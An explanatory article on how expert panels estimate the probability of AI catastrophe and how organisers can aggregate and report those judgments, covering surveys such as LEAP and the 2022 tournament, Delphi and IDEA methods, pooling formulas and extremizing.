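# Reporting Individual Expert Judgments or a Single Panel Number for AI Risk

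## What a panel number is and what can be reported beside it

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgments about something uncertain, usually as probabilities. Engineers, climate scientists and health agencies use it mostly when they must make a decision before better data are available. Researchers now ask people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) similar questions, including whether AI will kill a great many people. Their answers differ widely. Whoever runs the panel has to decide what to report, and the public often sees a panel number, which is a single figure, such as 5%, that represents the view of the whole group.

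Careful elicitation is a long interview. Morgan, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who has run such interviews on climate change and reactor costs, illustrates the method in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* with a toy case, a colleague's estimate of the drive to the airport. Morgan first asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls that it once took an hour and he missed his flight, so he raises the maximum to 65 minutes. Morgan then asks for the minimum and points in between, such as the chance that the drive takes more than 40 minutes, until the answers trace a full probability curve. Morgan asks for the best guess last, because people who start from a number tend to stay too close to it.

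AI surveys require less work from experts. The form for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave an expected time of around 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends monthly surveys to 339 experts, is among the more demanding. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons averaging 92 words.

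### A probability for something that has never happened

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain by counting how many of the days with that forecast were wet. By contrast, an expert's 5% chance of an AI catastrophe is a subjective probability, which Morgan describes as a statement of one person's belief, informed by all the evidence that person has. Roughly, the expert would be as surprised by the catastrophe as by drawing the only red ball from an urn of twenty balls.

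Such a belief has to obey the laws of probability, and as evidence from many identical events accumulates, it should converge on the observed frequency. AI catastrophe has no base rate, meaning a frequency in a set of comparable past cases, because there are no past cases and people disagree about what would count as comparable. Waiting does not help much either. An expert who said 1% and an expert who said 30% both thought 2100 would more likely arrive without a catastrophe, so that outcome would do little to show whose forecast was better, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check.

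That leaves coherence as a check, and groups of experts do poorly on it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

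Wording may change estimates of catastrophe even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Katja Grace, who leads the researcher survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. She adds that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5.

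Morgan argues that elicitation requires a topic on which some people have predictive expertise, and that the existence of such people is more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. AI catastrophe depends heavily on such behaviour. Grace and colleagues concede that there are no established methods for making these judgments well. Grace defends collecting them anyway because every policy already relies on some guess about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. That is a good reason to collect the answers, but not to treat 5% as a measurement.

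Numbers are at least less ambiguous than words. Morgan reports that when members of a senior advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put figures on proposed verbal terms, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude.

A panel figure also depends on who sat on the panel. Grace and colleagues wanted a sample of a population, so they wrote to every author they could reach from six leading publication venues, and 15% took part. Morgan instead wants a group that covers all the major schools of thought in a field, whether or not it is representative. In a panel chosen that way, the average depends on how many seats the organiser gave to each school. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much the choice of people might matter. An audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the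 researchers' question about extinction and gave a mean of 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had selected itself, and the wording, answer format and date also differed, so the choice of people does not explain the whole gap.

### Which catastrophe

News reports use "catastrophe" for events that differ in size by a factor of millions. In mid-2026 LEAP's organisers asked the same experts about two such events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives one set of forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and another for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, sets its threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage,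 or civilization-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

Extinction is narrower than any of these. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

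| Outcome | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | median 62% |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or civilization-scale intangible harm, 2025–2030, with no added safeguards | 272 experts (MIT) | mean of at least 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |
| AI-related death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2050 | LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | median 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
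| Extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament, as cited by Grace and colleagues | median 3% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI, no date | AI researchers in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Most of the gap between 1% and 62% in the table comes from differences in the questions. An AI system that kills a tenth of humanity has also killed fifty people, so a coherent forecaster cannot give the larger disaster a higher probability. Disempowerment does not fit into this ordering, since people could permanently lose control without any deaths. The dates also differ, and LEAP's two figures for the death of 10% of humanity each assume a particular course of AI progress, so neither is an overall forecast.

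A reader also cannot work out a group's figure for one outcome from its figure for another, because the ratio between the two differs from group to group. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's results for all causes by 2100. The median domain expert put 20% on a catastrophe and 6% on extinction, a ratio of about three to one. The median superforecaster put 9% on a catastrophe and 1% on extinction, a ratio of nine to one.

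The MIT result is the easiest to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave 21.5% for the risk from dangerous AI capabilities and included the definition. Without the definition, that figure sounds like a forecast of mass death, even though $100 billion in losses meets the definition without anyone dying. That amount is only about five times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded in 2025.

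The researcher survey has the opposite problem, because it joins two outcomes in one question. Philosophers have reasons to group them. *Extinction of the human species* follows Nick Bostrom in counting permanent collapse and some dystopias as existential risks alongside extinction, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone and rejects that definition. But nobody can separate the two outcomes in the survey's answers afterwards. Grace says in the FAQ that it is unclear how much of the 5% belongs to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The survey therefore does not support the claim that "experts see a 5% chance of extinction".

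### What to print beside the number

Suppose that five experts have answered one well-defined question, and that their probabilities are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The organiser can publish, in rough order of disclosure:

1. The group figure alone. This is 5% if the organiser takes the median and about 17% if the organiser takes the mean, a choice with a literature of its own.
2. The group figure with a measure of spread: a median of 5%, say, with the middle half of the answers between 1% and 20%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the researcher survey, does this for its extinction questions. Beside the 5% median for the main wording stands an interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of 19 percentage points.
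3. Every answer, without names. Readers can now see that one expert in the group is at 60%. AI Impacts promised participants in 2022 that it would publish a dataset and keep their responses anonymous.
4. Every answer, with names. Economists have a working model in the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* and its European twin, which together poll more than 80 economists on policy questions. Panelists vote under their own names and can add comments and references.
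5. A collective text with dissents. The members agree on a conclusion in words, and anyone who rejects part of it says so in print, as judges do.

The ordering is loose at the end, since a text with dissents may contain fewer numbers than an anonymous dataset. But such a text adds reasons and leaves room for views that agreed wording tends to drop. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents report.

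Readers can compute the median from the five answers, but they can't recover the answers from the median alone. An average of 5% could equally come from five people who all said 5%.

An individual judgment is visible if readers can see it and attributable if they can tie it to an identified person. Discussions of transparency in AI forecasting often fail to distinguish the two, and most of what the panels publish is at best visible. Grace and colleagues print a chart of 800 individual responses, with one bar for each researcher, but readers can't tell which researcher gave which response. MIT quotes its experts at length without naming them.

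Attributable estimates of AI risk come mostly from outside the panels. They are the "P(doom)" figures, short for probability of doom, that well-known people give in interviews and posts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites one of 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, taken from a list on Wikipedia. These figures cannot safely be compared, because the people who gave them were not answering the same question. One may mean extinction and another the loss of human control, by 2100 or at any time. The panels' answers are comparable, but the public cannot identify who gave them.

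### The case for one number and the case against

Supporters of a single estimate can argue that it stops people from choosing whichever expert suits their policy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 99% chance of catastrophe from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a probability of effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. With a range that wide, a minister or a lobbyist can accurately quote an eminent expert in support of almost any policy. A median removes that choice if the organisers decide how to compute it before they see the answers. Murphy and colleagues make a similar case for LEAP, which they present as a remedy for the anecdotes and bold claims that dominate public debate about AI.

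An institution can also act on a single number. MIT's study compares its 10% with established risk-governance frameworks, most of which would treat such a chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require mitigation. An institution would struggle to apply a threshold like that to 272 separate answers. Averaging may also improve accuracy. Grace and colleagues doubt that their respondents are accurate forecasters across the range of questions, but they note that in other settings the average of many noisy guesses has been fairly close to the truth.

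Averaging helps when experts make scattered errors about the same thing, but opponents of the single figure say this is not the case with AI. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If half of a panel says 1% because AI is a tool, and the other half says 40% because it is an agent, the mean is about 20%. Nobody on the panel believes that figure, and a reader who sees only the mean can't tell what the experts disagree about. Field's evidence is modest, because only about one in ten people who received the survey replied, and the clusters are based on agreement with statements rather than on probabilities. Any such split also doesn't follow professional lines in LEAP, where Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy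 specialists.

The other complaint is that nobody is accountable for a panel figure, whatever the outcome. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. If AI succeeds, the experts who said less than 30% will have something to explain, and those who said more than 81% may have had reasons worth hearing on the next question, but a reader who has only the median can't identify either group. The main forecast about AI catastrophe may not be resolved in time to be useful, so readers have to judge the experts who make it mostly by smaller forecasts like this one.

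## How many estimates become one number

A panel can combine its experts' answers into one through discussion or calculation. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call these behavioural and mathematical aggregation. In behavioural aggregation, a facilitator leads a discussion and tries to bring the experts to a consensus. In mathematical aggregation, the experts answer independently and an analyst applies a formula to their answers, which Hanea and Nane consider more transparent and objective. Many panels do both, because the client wants a single answer and the experts may still disagree after the discussion.

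### Discussion: Delphi and IDEA

Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation began developing in the early 1950s, is a discussion held on paper. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, presented it as a way to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires, which works roughly like this:

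1. Every expert answers the question alone, in writing.
2. The organiser reports the spread of answers to the group, including the range that holds the middle half, without revealing who said what.
3. Experts whose answers fall outside that range defend them or change them.
4. The experts see the arguments and answer again, and the organiser takes the median or another aggregate of the last round.

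Even Delphi therefore ends with a formula, unless everyone converges on the same number.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) argues for anonymity because, in meetings, people give in to the majority and whoever talks most has the most influence, though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. In 1968 Dalkey tested this on groups of 11 to 30 students, who gave about 13,000 answers to almanac questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimate less accurate, while anonymous feedback made it more accurate.

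Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions usually converge from round to round. The experts may be learning from each other, or they may be tired of defending themselves, since the procedure asks only the outliers for a defence and an expert without strong views can avoid the work by moving toward the middle. In the almanac experiments, how far students moved depended on their distance from both the group's median and the true answer, so conformity and knowledge both seem to have played a part. Nobody can separate the two for AI catastrophe, because there is no known answer to compare the estimates with. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Researchers continued to use the method despite this criticism, including Saeri (2026), in *Prioritization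 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for the MIT study of 272 experts.

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's rounds of private answers but drops the aim of consensus. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. According to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, the discussion is there to clear up ambiguous wording, to promote critical thinking and to share evidence. SaferAI, an organisation that builds quantitative models of AI risk, uses the protocol to estimate how much AI systems help cybercriminals. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the steps:

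1. Investigate. Each expert studies a model that splits an attack into parts, such as the number of attackers and the chance that each stage succeeds. For each part the expert sees a test task and estimates the value on the assumption that this task is the hardest one an AI system can solve. The expert also writes down reasons.
2. Discuss. The organisers collect the answers, summarise them with medians, and steer the conversation toward the largest disagreements.
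3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second answer in private, and is free to repeat the first.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically and let the experts comment on the result.

For each estimate, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The best guess comes after the extremes for the same reason as in Morgan's question about the drive to the airport. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues leave out the confidence question because it would ask experts how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

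The procedure takes a lot of expert time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for one ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. Ten factors at five levels of AI capability would have required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the organisers skipped the steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

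SaferAI's earlier pilot was much quicker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave experts seven and a half minutes to make each estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The organisers then removed two experts who had misread the question, as later conversations confirmed, and averaged the remaining answers. Discussion is supposed to catch such misreadings, but five minutes may not have been enough. Removing the two experts was reasonable, but it made the published averages depend on a decision the organisers took after seeing the answers.

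Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on natural-resource questions whose answers they could check. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, they report that pooled judgments were almost always better than individual ones and that the discussion round improved both.

### Three formulas and five experts

The linear pool multiplies each expert's probability by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean. Some organisers instead set the weights by the experts' scores on questions with known answers. The median is the middle probability when the experts' probabilities are put in order.

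The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n experts together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so researchers also call it logarithmic or geometric pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes it and the linear pool as by far the most studied methods.

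Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The corresponding odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4. The product of these odds is about 0.00000053, and its fifth root is 0.0556, which corresponds to a probability of 5.3%. A second panel answers the same question with 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%.

| Formula | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 80% | 4%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6% |
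|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.2% | 5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | 5.0% |

The two panels have the same median, although the experts on the second nearly agree and those on the first differ by a factor of 800. The means differ, mostly because of one expert on the first panel, whose estimate of 80% contributes 16 of the 21.2 percentage points in that panel's mean.

The formulas respond differently when one expert's answer changes. If the highest answer moves from 80% to 99%, the mean rises to 25.0% and the geometric mean of odds rises from 5.3% to 9.6%. If instead the lowest answer moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 2.2%. The median stays at 5% in both cases. An answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero unless another expert answers 100%, so the analyst has to drop such answers or replace them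 with a small number, and the number chosen affects the result.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this sensitivity as an advantage, because geometric pooling "takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities to outcomes". That makes sense if an expert who says 0.001% knows something that an expert who says 0.1% does not. This is doubtful for AI catastrophe, since a change of wording can move people's estimates so far.

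Dalkey shows that, whatever the true value, the mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individuals, and the median is at least as close to the truth as half of the group. Dalkey calls this a very weak statement, and it is weaker still for a one-off catastrophe. When experts estimate a date, some are too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancel. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome counts as 100% or 0%, and every expert's estimate errs in the same direction. If the catastrophe in the example happens, the mean is off by 78.8 percentage points, the same as the experts' average error. Scoring rules that penalise large errors more than proportionally still favour the mean over an expert picked at random.

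### The gap between mean and median in AI surveys

Surveys about AI risk tend to produce lopsided answers like those of the first panel. In a February 2026 survey, AI safety leaders who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the extremes were 5% and 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more, and their answers account for at least 10.7 of the mean's 34 percentage points. Most respondents had already decided that the risk deserved their attention, so neither the median nor the mean represents the views of AI experts in general.

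The gap was proportionally wider in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where one wording of the question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could have reported "one in twenty" or "one in six" from the same answers, so organisers need to choose the formula in advance, based on the decision it will inform.

The median also changes less than the mean when respondents drop out. The 2023 organisers randomly assigned researchers one of three question wordings, and AI Impacts reports a median of 5% or 10% for each. Critics suspected that unworried researchers had dropped out or skipped these questions. Katja Grace replies with a worst case, in which the least worried 5% left the survey early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. This argument doesn't work for the mean,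 which would fall if a group of people with answers near zero were added back. It also doesn't cover the 85% of invited researchers who never took part. For them, Grace relies on other evidence, such as the fact that the invitation didn't mention risk.

Estimates of damage can also be lopsided. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the human experts' combined distribution has such a long upper tail that its mean is above the 75th percentile.

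### Claims with several steps

Arguments about AI catastrophe often run through several steps, for example that someone builds a dangerous system and that safeguards then fail. An organiser may ask about each step separately, pool the answers to each, and multiply. This can go badly wrong. Suppose that three experts judge step A, and then step B on the assumption that A has happened:

| | Step A | Step B, given A | Both steps |
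|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expert 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The medians of the two steps multiply to 0.25, which nobody on the panel believes. It is five times the second expert's figure, nearly three times the third's, and just over half of the first's. Using the mean or the geometric mean of odds also gives 0.25, because both are 0.5 for each step. If the organiser instead multiplies within each expert first and then pools the products, the median is 0.09, the geometric mean of odds is 0.14 and the mean is 0.20, all below the 0.25 that the panel would have published.

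This happens because the experts disagree about where the difficulty lies. Expert 3 thinks A is unlikely but that B would almost surely follow, while Expert 2 thinks nearly the reverse. Pooling each step separately produces a middling estimate for each and loses the link between each expert's two estimates. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn of a related problem. Experts who estimate narrow steps may each have a different mechanism in mind, and the combined result may not describe any coherent scenario.

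SaferAI solves this by keeping each expert's answers together. Its simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's own ranges, calculates the total, and repeats. For the three experts in the table, ignoring their ranges, it would return 0.45, 0.05 and 0.09 equally often, with a mean of 0.20. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues call it "statistically unsound" to directly aggregate experts' most likely values across several factors.

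A panel can multiply each expert's own estimates together only if every expert answers every question. If it sends biological questions to biologists and software questions to engineers, it has to multiply estimates from different people. Dividing the questions this way may be the better design if each group knows its own step well, but the product is then the organiser's judgment.

### Why no formula keeps every desirable property

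The three experts also illustrate a more general difficulty. It seems reasonable to ask the following of a pooling rule:

- If all the experts give an event the same probability, the group figure is that probability.
- The group figure for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Otherwise an organiser could change the chance of catastrophe by dividing "no catastrophe" into finer categories.
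- It makes no difference whether the experts update on new evidence before the organiser pools their forecasts, or the organiser pools first and updates the result. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls this external Bayesianality.

No rule meets all of these conditions when there are three or more possible outcomes, unless it gives one expert all the weight. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, cite theorems from the early 1980s showing that only weighted averages meet the conditions about unanimity and about depending on one event at a time. But a weighted average that gives weight to more than one expert breaks the condition about updating.

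In the table, the same evidence leads to different panel numbers depending on whether the experts' forecasts are averaged before or after updating. The mean probability of A is 0.5 and the mean probability of both steps is 0.197. If A happens, an organiser who has already pooled the forecasts divides 0.197 by 0.5 and gets 39% for B. If the experts update first, their probabilities for B are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, which average 50%. The pooled forecast gives 39% because it treats the experts as rival theories and gives more weight to those who thought A more likely. Expert 1 gave A the highest probability, so that expert's weight rises from a third to 60% when A happens.

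Geometric pooling passes this test and gives 50% for B either way, but its figure for A depends on the list of outcomes. The pooled probability of A is 50% if the organiser asks only whether A happens, but 42% if the organiser lists three outcomes (A and B, A without B, and no A) and pools the same beliefs. The median has a simpler problem, because its figures for these three outcomes (9%, 45% and 50%) add up to 104%.

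An organiser therefore has to decide which failure matters least. Tammet and colleagues argue that lists of properties can't settle this, because the right rule depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers. They show that a weighted average is exactly right when one of several alternatives is true, each report is correct under its own alternative, and the weights are the probabilities of the alternatives. Field found a similar split between experts who see AI as a tool and experts who see it as an agent. If only one of these views is right, averaging is defensible, but the weights should reflect how likely each view is to be right. The number of panelists who hold a view is at best a rough substitute for that probability. Geometric pooling is exact in other situations, such as when all the experts are repeating the same evidence.

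### Extremizing

Neither kind of average can fall outside the range of the experts' answers, but sometimes the combined estimate should. Tammet and colleagues give the example of two models that assess the same claim, one from an image and the other from a text. Both start at 50%, their evidence is independent, and each arrives at 80%. Any average is 80%, but someone who had seen both the image and the text should be at 94%, because the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1.

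Forecasters call the usual correction extremizing. The analyst averages the experts' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the group figure away from 50%. With two experts, a factor of 2 reproduces the 94%. The argument is that each forecaster is cautious because they hold only part of the available evidence, so the group as a whole has grounds to be more confident. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

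Extremizing makes the group estimate worse when the experts share their evidence, because it counts the same facts twice. This is a serious worry for AI panels, since AI researchers read many of the same papers. Overconfidence also weakens the case for extremizing. Tammet and colleagues calculate that if two experts with independent evidence each double the log-odds that their evidence supports, the right extremizing factor is 1, which means no adjustment. If they exaggerate more than that, the analyst should pull the group figure back toward 50%.

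The choice of starting probability matters even more for a low-probability catastrophe. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say 5%. If both started at 50%, each has found strong evidence against the catastrophe, and the formula that Tammet and colleagues derive gives a combined probability of about 0.3%. If both started at 1%, each has found evidence for it, and the same formula gives about 22%. Standard extremizing assumes a 50% start, so it always pushes a low figure lower. Tournament organisers can check that assumption, and tune the factor, on resolved questions. AI catastrophe has no base rate to start from, so an organiser who wants to extremize a panel's 5% has to choose the starting probability, and that choice determines whether the published figure goes up or down.

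## Publishing the full spread of forecasts

Organisers who publish all of a panel's answers don't have to defend one formula for combining them, because readers can apply another. If organisers publish only the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, readers can see how far apart the middle half of the panel is but learn little about its most and least worried members. Readers learn even less from the share of experts who hold a view. For example, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That figure would be the same whether most of the majority wanted to slow development or stop it.

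### Extinction forecasts in 2022

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is an early example of how much a median can leave out. Its 169 participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way, but at the end the median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Saeri attributes "roughly a 3% chance" to the tournament's forecasters in general, which leaves out the superforecasters' much lower figure.

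Individual answers were much further apart than that. If we leave out the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile of all participants' forecasts was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, a ratio of nearly 400,000. The groups' medians differ by a factor of only about eight, so most of the spread must be among members of the same group.

On a chart that runs from 0% to 100%, forecasts of one in a million and one in a thousand look like the same point. Yet with eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to 8 million. A logarithmic scale separates the two, but it cannot show the forecasts of the seven people who answered zero. It may also suggest more precision than the forecasts have, since few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart.

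### How LEAP collects its forecasts

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, has many questions that record each expert's uncertainty as well as a best guess. Murphy and colleagues looked for people policymakers would likely consult. Of the 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Twelve of the experts have appeared on *TIME*'s lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and the organisers report their answers separately.

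Each panelist gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for a quantity such as the percentage of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The panelist thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second, and a 75% chance of falling below the third.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the organisers offer prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. The scoring rule for percentiles gives experts a reason to report what they believe. If x is an expert's 25th-percentile forecast and y is the outcome, the penalty is

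0.25 × (y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast

0.75 × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

Raising the forecast by one point therefore lowers the penalty by 0.25 if the outcome turns out higher and raises it by 0.75 if the outcome turns out lower. The two effects balance when the expert thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of being lower, because 0.75 × 25% equals 0.25 × 75%. Murphy and colleagues note that the incentive may weaken if prizes are not proportional to accuracy, since large prizes for the top few can reward extreme forecasts. The incentive is also weak for forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, because experts would wait decades for their scores.

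The organisers then reweight the answers, because the people who accept an invitation differ from those who decline. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, against 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, against 18% of those invited. The correction, called raking, goes through the characteristics one at a time:

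1. The analyst scales the weights so that each of the four professions counts for a quarter of the total.
2. The analyst scales them again so that people with ties to Effective Altruism count for 14%, which slightly upsets the balance of professions.
3. The analyst does the same for lab employment, age, gender, experience, education and continent, then returns to the beginning and repeats until every share is close to its target.

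Murphy and colleagues found that the weights made no substantial difference to the results, which is reassuring about the characteristics they measured. But raking can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as if people who find long-range forecasts silly were more likely to ignore the invitation. The targets also come from the organisers' initial list of invitees, so the weights make the panel resemble that list, which may differ from AI experts in general.

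Readers see this material in summary. Murphy and colleagues describe the panelists by profession and employer, and introduce quotations with phrases such as "one expert writes". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians, quartiles, some deciles and smoothed curves. For example, when asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the lowest tenth of the experts gave 10% or less and the highest tenth gave 95% or more. Readers can't tell who is in either group, or whether the same people gave extreme answers to other questions.

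The written reasons make up for some of this. On the Millennium question, experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human research as substantial help, while those with low forecasts read the phrase more strictly, so some of the disagreement was about the question's wording. The organisers dropped another question, on AI in school lessons, after finding that forecasters had read it in opposite ways. A wide spread can suggest that forecasters read a question differently, but only their written reasons can confirm it.

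### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A panel's forecasts can be widely spread because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues measure both with a pooled distribution. They fit a smooth probability curve to each expert's three percentiles, then take the weighted average of the curves. This is the linear pool applied to whole distributions instead of single probabilities.

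The law of total variance divides the spread of the pooled distribution into two parts:

total variance = average within-expert variance + variance of the experts' means

In symbols, if expert i has weight wᵢ, and that expert's curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², then

total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

where the weights sum to 1 and μ is the weighted average of the experts' means. The sum that contains σᵢ² measures within-expert uncertainty, and the sum that contains the distances from μ measures between-expert disagreement.

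Suppose one expert expects 10% of work hours to involve AI, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If they are weighted equally, the pooled mean is 20%. Their own variances are 25 and 225, which average 125, and the 10-point distance between each expert's mean and the pooled mean adds 100. The total variance is 225, so the pooled standard deviation is 15 points. Two experts who both expected 20%, each with a standard deviation of 15 points, would produce the same pooled mean and standard deviation, but they would have no disagreement for a policymaker to ask them to discuss.

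Across all the LEAP questions that let experts express a range, within-expert uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and between-expert disagreement for 51%. If debate brought every expert to the same mean on a question with that split, but left their individual ranges unchanged, the variance would halve. The standard deviation would fall by only about 30%, so most of the forecast's width would remain. Among members of the public, within-forecaster uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variance.

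The split changes with the question and the date. For work hours, the within-expert share falls from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, so disagreement accounts for more of the variance in the later forecast. For the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement instead falls from 59% of the variance for 2027 to 52% for 2040.

These percentages are not very exact. The experts give no information about values below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so half of each expert's probability is distributed according to the assumed shape of the fitted curve. Variance is sensitive to these extremes, where Murphy and colleagues caution that the results may be less reliable. They also point out that averaging the experts' distributions isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, since the average of well-calibrated distributions can be badly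 calibrated.

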